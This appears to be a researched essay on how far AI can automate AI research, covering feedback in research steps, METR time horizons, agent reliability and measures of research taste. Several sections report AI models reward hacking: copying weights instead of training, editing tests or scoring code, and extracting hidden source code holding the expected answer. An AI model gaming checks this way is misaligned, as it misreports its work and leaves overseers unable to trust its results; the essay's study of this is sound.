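Writing, running and debugging the code for an experiment resemble a game, because a computer can quickly show whether an attempt worked. Choosing what to study, or judging whether a success in a small model will carry over to a large one, is more like driving, because researchers find out late, and at great expense, whether they were right.

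### One project from start to finish

Most language models use *attention*, a calculation that compares each word fragment in a text with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so researchers look for cheaper versions that skip most of them. A project to find one would go through these steps:

1. The team chooses a question. It could work on better training data instead, but it thinks cheaper attention will pay off more.
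2. It designs an experiment. This means picking a rule for which comparisons to skip, a small model to try it on, and an ordinary model of the same size to compare it with.
3. Someone writes the code, or an AI does.
4. The team runs the code, which trains both models for hours or days.
5. It debugs the code, because the first version often crashes or learns badly.
6. It reads the results. The new model does a little better on some tests and a little worse on others, and part of the difference is luck.
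7. It judges whether the gain will hold at full scale, in a model that may take thousands of times more computation to train.
8. It merges the change into the company's next big training run, along with other teams' changes.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the work as a similar chain, in which a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely, into over sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

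The table gives rough ratings of the eight steps on the five features that separate games from driving.

| Field or step | Speed of feedback | Trustworthiness of feedback | Cost of one attempt | Cost of an error | Clarity of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Minutes | Exact | Almost nothing | A lost game | Complete |
| Contest mathematics | Seconds | Exact for formal proofs | Almost nothing | A wrong answer | Complete |
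| Driving | Instant for common mistakes, years for rare ones | Partial | A car and real hours | Possibly a death | Partial |
| Choosing a question | Months or years | Low | A whole project | Months spent on a dead end | Low |
| Designing an experiment | Days | Medium | Some thought | A wasted run or a false conclusion | Medium |
| Writing the code | Minutes | High for crashes, low for hidden bugs | Almost nothing | Small if someone catches it | High |
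| Running it | Minutes to days | High | Computing power | A lost run | High |
| Debugging | Minutes to days | High for crashes, low for subtle faults | A short run | A hidden fault in later results | High |
| Reading the results | Days | Medium, because of luck and faulty metrics | Repeat runs | A useless change that looks good | Medium |
| Judging whether a gain will hold at full scale | Weeks or months | Low until someone trains a large model | A larger run | A good idea dropped or a bad one kept | High |
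| Merging it into a training run | Months | Medium, because many changes go in together | A share of a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars | A worse or later model | Medium |

The middle of a research project is most like a game, because there is hardly any feedback at the very beginning, and feedback gets slower and more expensive towards the end.

### Quick and exact scores

While a model trains, a program records its *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word fragment. Researchers plot the loss as a curve and can start reading it within minutes. A curve that shoots upwards means something has broken. Speed is just as easy to measure. A researcher runs the old and new code, checks that both give the same answer, and compares the times.

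AI has improved very quickly at work with scores like these. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

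A crash is a clear signal too, because it either happens or it doesn't. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company thinks a person would have needed two or three days.

Other faults are harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that AI agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

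### Gaming the score

A score is a good guide only if the easiest way to raise it is to do the work. METR gave AI models a script that *fine-tunes* a language model (trains an existing model a bit further) and asked them to make it run faster. The evaluation timed the training and checked that the finished weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, were nearly the same as the original script's. But the quickest way to get the same weights is to copy them and skip the training. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, METR reported that models cheated on this task almost every time.

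Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without achieving what it is meant to measure. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) also describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code.

Newer agents also cheat. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent repeatedly rewrote the program that controls it, keeping changes that raised its grade on a set of tasks. The experimenters then tested several versions on a different kind of task, rewriting small programs for graphics chips. The score depended on correct numbers and speed, which is about as exact as feedback in AI research gets, but the original version still cheated 55% of the time. After many rewrites the rate fell to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent designed by people. This is mildly encouraging, because the grade used to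 select the rewrites didn't measure cheating, but an agent that cheats on a third of such tasks still needs someone to check its work.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) blames conditions common in automated research: many possible actions, a fuzzy objective, and wide permissions on the computer where the agent works. A chess program works under none of these conditions.

Some metrics fail even when nobody tampers with them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists several:

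- One task is to teach an image classifier new categories without making it forget the old ones. The metric averages the classifier's accuracy over the categories it has seen so far. A classifier that learned nothing new got about the same score as a published method.
- Another is to help a simulated robot called Hopper learn to move. The robot gets a bonus for every moment it stays upright, so it can collect 1,000 points in a run from that bonus alone.

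A person who reads the agent's code will probably notice copied weights. The problem with the classifier's score is harder to notice. The agent has broken no rule and the arithmetic is correct, so someone has to realise that the score itself is misleading.

Benchmarks for whole models have the same weakness. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them, and that most developers don't track or disclose this. Even a real gain may matter little to users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although it improved technically about as much as expected from its extra training computation. METR's maintainers showed that in programming, a change can pass every test and still not be what people want.

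### How much is luck?

Results are hard to interpret even when the metric is sound. If two models each answer about half of a benchmark's *n* questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(0.5/*n*). With 500 questions that is about 3 percentage points, so a real gain of one point would be hard to distinguish from noise. For a one-point gain to equal two standard errors, the benchmark would need about 20,000 questions, and a half-point gain would need 80,000. Testing both models on the same questions reduces the noise, but training the same model twice also gives slightly different results, so a careful team may have to train each version several times.

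In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun describes these problems at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company where Sun leads *pre-training*, the first stage of training a model. Sun writes that as tasks get harder, the computing power needed for a statistically clear signal grows enormously. The company also keeps updating its training data, so an experiment on last month's data might give the opposite result on today's.

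The rules of Go determine the winner, but in MiniMax's project on attention a person had to decide which tests mattered most. Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* compares ordinary attention with a lighter version that needs less computation because it uses mostly nearby text. Both versions scored 99 on two tests with texts of about 32,000 tokens. On one test with texts four times as long, ordinary attention scored 90 and the lighter version 72. The lighter version did better on one instruction-following benchmark and two agent evaluations, while ordinary attention did better at programming and hard science questions.

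### Will a small gain survive in a large model?

Researchers try ideas on small models because large ones are too expensive. This works as well as it does because of *scaling laws*, regular relationships between the computation used to train a model and its performance. Bengio and colleagues report that these have held as model size grew by six orders of magnitude. In a common form, the loss is *a* × *C*^(−*b*), where *C* is the training computation, *a* sets the starting level, and *b* sets how quickly the loss falls as computation grows.

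However, a new method can improve *a* and make *b* worse. In an invented example where *C* = 1 for the small experiment, the old method has a loss of *C*^(−0.10) and the new one has a loss of 0.95 × *C*^(−0.09).

| Training computation | Loss of the new method compared with the old |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% lower |
| 10 | 2.8% lower |
| 100 | 0.5% lower |
| 10,000 | 4% higher |

A team that ran only the small experiment would adopt a method that makes the real model worse. If it also trained models at 10 and 100 times the size, it could see the advantage shrink. But all three runs together would take 111 times as much compute as the first, and luck could easily hide a 0.5% difference.

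Small-scale tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would work well at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use, gives big improvements at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale. A team that tested it only on small models might have dropped it.

MiniMax made the first kind of mistake with an earlier model. It mixed ordinary attention with a kind that needs less computation, and its small models did as well on the usual leaderboards as models with ordinary attention. But a larger one was clearly worse at problems that required several steps of reasoning. Sun's team built new small tests for this weakness and improved the mixed design until it seemed to match the ordinary one, but they hadn't run the experiments to find out whether those tests would still predict results at an even larger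 scale. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported that the next model would use a new form of attention that needs less computation.

AI agents run into the same problem as people. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the AI safety question of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the result of the weak supervisor alone and the result of training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the score didn't measure everything Anthropic needed to know, because the result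 didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products.

### What a failed experiment costs

A failed experiment in AI research hurts nobody, the team can run it again with a small change, and the team usually learns something from the failure. Experiments are also taking less labour. Anthropic says that writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result now take almost no human time, though they still use computing power.

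OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6% of it went on the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Some of the experiments were "derisking runs", Epoch AI's term for runs that prepare for a final run. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they don't fit the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, in which one big run takes most of the computing power.

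Bengio and colleagues estimate the computing cost of a single leading training run at about $500 million. A trial at 1% of that size would cost about $5 million. If OpenAI had spent all of the remaining $4.5 billion on such trials, it could have run about 900 in 2024. That is far too few for a learning method like AlphaZero's, which used 44 million games of chess.

OpenAI still describes computing power as a limit on its research, even though it can buy more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though this also has to pay for serving its customers. OpenAI thinks computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. When AI agents can write the code for any number of experiments, a company will have many more ideas than it can test, so research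 taste, the skill of choosing the right ones, will become more valuable.

The last step is the slowest and most expensive. Training a leading model takes months and combines many teams' changes, so if the model disappoints, it is hard to tell which change was to blame. Some faults also appear only at that scale. MiniMax had serious numerical precision problems during the reinforcement learning for its M1 model, and Sun writes that discovering such problems is often much harder than solving them. Companies can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly training a finished model further, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

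### What researchers say holds them back

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and the answers show where these researchers expect automation to be difficult. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

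Possible limits on automating AI research came up in 16 of the interviews, with computing power mentioned in 11 and data in 5. Some who mentioned computing power thought engineers would solve the problem, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can produce plenty of ideas.

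One professor expected AI to search through the huge number of settings that affect how a model trains, and saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student replied, in effect, that nobody can recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so it's very hard to tell whether an AI has had one. They may both be right, because they were talking about different steps. Every run in a search through settings gets a score, but a choice of research direction may not get one for years.

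Most people at the leading companies saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched progress up close, but some sceptics pointed out that the companies need to please investors.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through personal connections and recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for sorting the answers. The counts show which concerns people raised, not how much each one will slow progress. The interviews took place more than a year ago, when AI did much less of the companies' work than it does now.

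Bengio and colleagues name two similar obstacles. Researchers work towards ambiguous goals, and they may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it's digital and has many clear measures of success. Both descriptions are accurate, but the clear measures apply mostly to writing, running and debugging code, while the ambiguity and delays come at the beginning and end of a project. This suggests that AI will do most of the tasks in AI research well before it can do whole projects alone. Even so, faster coding and debugging let a team try more ideas.

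*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics. Much of AI research advances by reasoning or simulation, but it also includes slow and expensive experiments, such as a training run that takes three months and costs half a billion dollars.

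A lot depends on how well small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues write that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the biggest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, computing power would be much less of an obstacle. They can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and AI might help them find better methods. The companies hold most of the evidence that would settle the question, such as records of which small gains held up at full scale.

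## How much does unreliability on long tasks hold AI back?

In early 2026 the best AI models succeeded four times in five at software tasks of a length that the best models had managed only half the time eight to ten months earlier. So unreliability holds AI back by less than a year on the parts of a research project that a computer can score. On the parts where nobody can quickly tell a good result from a bad one, an AI has to be right almost every time, and reaching that reliability could take about three years.

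### From human hours to a success curve

These figures come from METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR gets it:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The set it used in early 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.
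2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if it has no reliable time.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt passes or fails.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
5. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen rate, usually 50% or 80%.

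The curve, which Alexander Barry sets out in an analysis for METR (2026), is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is 12 hours and *β* is about 0.6. The curve therefore predicts that it succeeds at 81% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 50% of 12-hour tasks.

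A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents that succeed are usually several times faster. The human times come from people who are new to each problem. METR compares them to the times a new employee or freelancer would need, so an experienced team member would often be faster.

### Is the gap closing?

GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of about a second in 2019. Since then the horizon has doubled about every 196 days on average, according to METR (2026). Growth has been faster since 2023, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate as one doubling every 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158.

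In November METR updated the measure with longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which cites The Information, the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Progress has been faster than forecasters expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

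The table gives both horizons for models from before the November update. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are the ones METR first reported, which it measured on a smaller set of tasks; they are listed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The others come from METR's data file, via Metavert.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
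| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

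The ratio isn't getting closer to 1, and the gap in hours has grown from a little over one hour for o3 to about 14 for Mythos Preview.

Barry's analysis suggests that the way METR fits the curve caused much of the jump in the gap between 50% and 80% time horizons when Opus 4.6 came out, though some commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the trend, thought the two measures were drifting apart. Opus 4.6 had a tenfold gap. It failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened its whole curve. When Barry changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The gap was then about fourfold, much like the other models'.

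If horizons keep doubling every 129 days and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon stays constant, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by a constant delay. New models' 80% horizons would reach today's 50% horizon in about 9 months if the ratio is 4.3, and in 14 months if it is 10.3. Delays so far have been near the short end of this range. The 50% horizon of o3 was 92 minutes, and ten months later Gemini 3.1 Pro had an 80% horizon of 90 minutes. Eight months after GPT-5, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon.

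An 80% success rate is too low for some work. Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the measure, writes in a note for METR (2026) that tasks that need high reliability and are hard to check may not be worth automating at success rates below 98%. METR doesn't report horizons at such rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

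The fitted curves still allow a rough guess if they keep the shape they had for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and horizons keep doubling every 129 days. AI would then complete a task it completes half the time today 98% of the time in two and a half to three and a half years. After that, each tenfold cut in failures would take another year and a half to two years, close to the pace of Karpathy's march of nines at Tesla. But METR hasn't tested the curves at such high success rates, and Opus 4.6's curve gives a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, which seems implausible.

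### Running out of tasks

METR's older tasks are too short to measure the newest models well. Only 5 of the 228 take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Longer tasks are slow to make because someone has to spend days on each one to time it. A statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human completion times.

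Cheating adds to the problem. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers at METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust.

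The same month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to what the model could do. METR concluded from this and other evidence that the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

### A hundred steps or five tries

Long tasks are harder partly because mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

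Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An AI that can do a task half the time will succeed at least once in five independent tries about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). But this helps only if a checker can tell which try worked.

Catching mistakes along the way helps just as much as making fewer of them. Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, but notices and redoes nine out of ten of those steps. About one step in a thousand still goes wrong, so the agent completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time. Building a checker that finds nine mistakes in ten may be much easier than making the agent err a tenth as often.

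So a high failure rate does little harm if someone can tell when an attempt has failed, the failure does no lasting damage, there are enough resources to try again, and the next attempt isn't likely to fail for the same reason.

Driving does badly on all three. A passenger may learn of a mistake only from the crash, and the car can't try the junction again. Cars that run the same software also tend to make the same mistakes, as when three Waymo cars drove into one construction closure on the same day.

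Programming and debugging do much better, because crashes are visible and programs are easy to rerun. But the failures are less independent than the calculation assumes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, METR found that the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Five tries would therefore raise its success rate from about 50% to about 65%, not 97%. The tasks it never solves need a better model or a person.

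### When research fails the test

The hardest research mistakes to deal with are those that produce a plausible result, such as a bug that lets some of a benchmark's questions into the training data. Researchers are unlikely to repeat work that seems to have succeeded.

Extra attempts can make this worse. If an agent tries five versions of an experiment and keeps the one with the highest score, a bug that inflates the score makes its version more likely to win. An imperfect checker can also let through many wrong answers on hard tasks. Suppose an AI is right one time in ten, and the checker passes every correct answer and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 10 correct answers and 9 wrong ones pass, so nearly half of the accepted work is wrong. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't reduce the share of accepted work that is wrong.

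Errors are not independent across copies of a model. If a model misunderstands a statistical test, so will every copy of it, including any copy that reviews the work. Some research steps can also hardly be repeated, such as a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A team can detect some of these failures by repeating an experiment with different random numbers, checking that a method that should make no difference makes none, or asking a second model from another company to write the code again from the description. These checks use computing power, and they work less well for detecting a wrong judgement about what the experiment means.

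### Measuring reliability on its own

Time horizons combine what an AI can do with how dependably it does it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to separate the two. They borrowed four qualities from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measured them in twelve ways:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent gets the same outcome, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
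- **Robustness:** whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and broken tools.
- **Predictability:** whether its confidence matches how often it is right.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm it does when it breaks them.

Researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, running each model on each task five times. They also reworded every instruction in five ways and made tools fail 20% of the time.

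Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases. It improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the assistant tasks, which are more open-ended. Agents often failed tasks that they had solved on another run. They handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the request. (Narayanan, who has made the same point elsewhere, is one of the co-authors.)

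This seems to conflict with METR's 80% horizon, which grew about ninefold between o3 and Mythos Preview, mainly because the two measure different things. The consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. So a model that goes from never solving a task to usually solving it gets a lower consistency score, although almost any user would prefer it. This may partly explain why small models were often as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem.

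The small gain in reliability is therefore weaker evidence of a long delay than it first appears. The finding about confidence matters more for research. Recent models are better *calibrated*, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But on the assistant tasks, they are no better than older models at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones, and some of the newest are worse. If an AI could flag its doubtful results, a researcher could check only those. Otherwise, someone has to check everything or accept some hidden errors.

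The study covers only two benchmarks, neither of which involves research, and ran each with only one kind of agent program. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability as agents become more autonomous, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but a poor replacement for a human one.

### How far to trust the trend

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's graph, which critics have attacked. *How to game the METR plot* objects that progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. METR later enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2023 then fell from 165 days to 131. The critics were right that the choice of tasks matters, but in this case the change made progress look faster.

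Kwa agrees that the horizon of any single model is imprecise, but says the slope is the important result because the trend covers such a wide range of task lengths that errors at one point hardly change it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times in various ways never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, though a systematic error in those times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

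*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth curves to the data, and they matched it about equally well, so the steady past trend doesn't settle how fast horizons will grow. A steady exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028, and an accelerating curve reaches it in November 2027. For tasks that would take a person 125 years, the two forecasts differ by more than two and a half years. Kwa replied that data going back to GPT-2 would favour steady growth or a slight acceleration.

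The same post argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. The post's method gave about 5 minutes for a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. Kwa answered that METR's curve already includes that variation because it is fitted to both the easy and hard tasks of each length. The statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The post's author withdrew part of the criticism but not the estimate. The 80% horizons could therefore be far off, and the delays calculated from them even further off.

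Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easier range on their way to the horizons of 2025, which explains some of their apparent speed. They are now well past it, and the horizon has kept growing quickly.

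The most important objection for AI research is that METR's tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained, involve no colleagues and are scored by a program, so they resemble the tasks companies use for reinforcement learning. Kwa accepts most of this. He says it is hard to make scorable tasks that don't overstate AI's ability, because that requires building more realistic training tasks than the companies do. Horizons also vary a lot between fields. Those in mathematics were similar to those on METR's tasks, but those for work that requires looking at a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the human work, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways when it does need help.

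In its November update, METR tried to address this by including work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful.

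## Can AI judge which experiments are worth running?

AI can already choose experiments well when someone else has set the problem and a computer scores each result. In an October 2026 test, the best model matched experts' score using less than half the computing power. AI is worse at judging which problems are worth working on, and it still draws wrong conclusions that an experienced researcher would catch.

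### What research taste is

*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at drawing the right lessons from results. In the project on more efficient attention, it meant choosing to work on attention rather than on training data, deciding which comparisons to skip and what to test the new model against, and judging whether a slightly better score was luck. *TastyBench*, a post about measuring these skills, compares choosing a direction to picking a mountain and choosing experiments to deciding how to climb it.

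Taste could be the last thing people contribute to AI research. Anthropic says people still have better taste than Claude, including in deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Its staff, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

Choosing experiments well matters more when computing power is scarce. OpenAI had enough of it in 2024 to run about 900 large trials. If one in 30 had found a real improvement, the company would have had 30 improvements. Choosing trials that were twice as likely to succeed would have given it 60, the same as running twice as many trials.

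AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, expects further gains in coding to matter less and less once AI does all of it, because a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back research. If there is an intelligence explosion, the group expects its main cause to be better taste in choosing experiments.

### Putting a number on taste

The AI Futures model needs a number for taste because it calculates research effort by multiplying the rate at which a company gets through experiments by the value it gets from each one. It gives the median researcher a value of 1 per experiment, and assumes that the best researcher in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much. In between, each *standard deviation*, the usual unit for how far someone is from the middle of a group, multiplies the value by the same factor. The best in a thousand is about three standard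 deviations above the median, or 3.1 to be exact, so

value per experiment = 3.7^(*s*/3.1),

where *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median.

| Standard deviations above the median | Position among researchers | Value per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Median | 1 |
| 1 | Top 16% | 1.5 |
| 2 | Top 2.3% | 2.3 |
| 3.1 | Top 0.1% | 3.7 |
| 9 | Beyond any person | 45 |

So 100 experiments that the best researcher in a thousand chose would be worth as much as 370 that a median researcher chose.

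The evidence for the shape of this curve includes a survey with 12 answers. If the formula is right, each standard deviation should bring the same gain near the top as it does lower down. In the survey, the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top researcher was 1.01 times the gain per standard deviation between the median and the top researcher, assuming the top researcher is the best of 1,000. It was 0.95 times if the top researcher is the best of 100. Both ratios are close to 1, but 12 guesses are weak evidence, and they cover only the human range. Nobody knows whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments 45 times as well, though the model limits how far taste can rise.

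The model also averages taste over a company's researchers, with AI replacing those whose taste it has surpassed. This probably undervalues the best researchers, because the directions they set affect everyone else's experiments.

The model assumes that an AI's *s* rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles. The model's forecast of the time between fully automated coding and superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks) is very sensitive to that amount. When AI Futures built the model in 2025, it had no direct measurement of how fast AI's taste was improving, so it estimated the rate from how quickly AI had improved on various other measures.

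### A contest on one chip

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured part of taste directly. They wrote eight research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Then they separated choosing experiments from coding:

1. The AI under test reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. It never writes or runs the code.
2. Another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the result.
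3. The AI under test reads the report and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of the chip's time.
4. A program scores its final answer on data that it hasn't seen.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem with the same coding model and the same 40 hours, but without AI help in designing experiments. Their best attempt on each problem became the baseline.

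An AI's *compute multiplier* is the chip time the expert baseline needed to reach a score divided by the chip time the AI needed. If the expert used 40 hours and the AI used 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03, while Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

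The quality of the final answers has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. This is probably because scores rise slowly late in an attempt, so an AI whose final answer is only slightly better can reach the expert's score many hours earlier. A forecaster who uses only the three-month figure may therefore overestimate progress.

In a separate check for new ideas, an AI model classified 540 of the models' final answers and found no component that wasn't already in published research. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their answers, 72% combined existing methods, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% changed a method's structure. So the test doesn't show that people are better at inventing things, and 40 hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to try.

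The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison was unfair to the AI because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, an AI would be much less useful in a laboratory if it needed twice the computing power whenever it had to invent its own measure of progress.

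### Predicting the result

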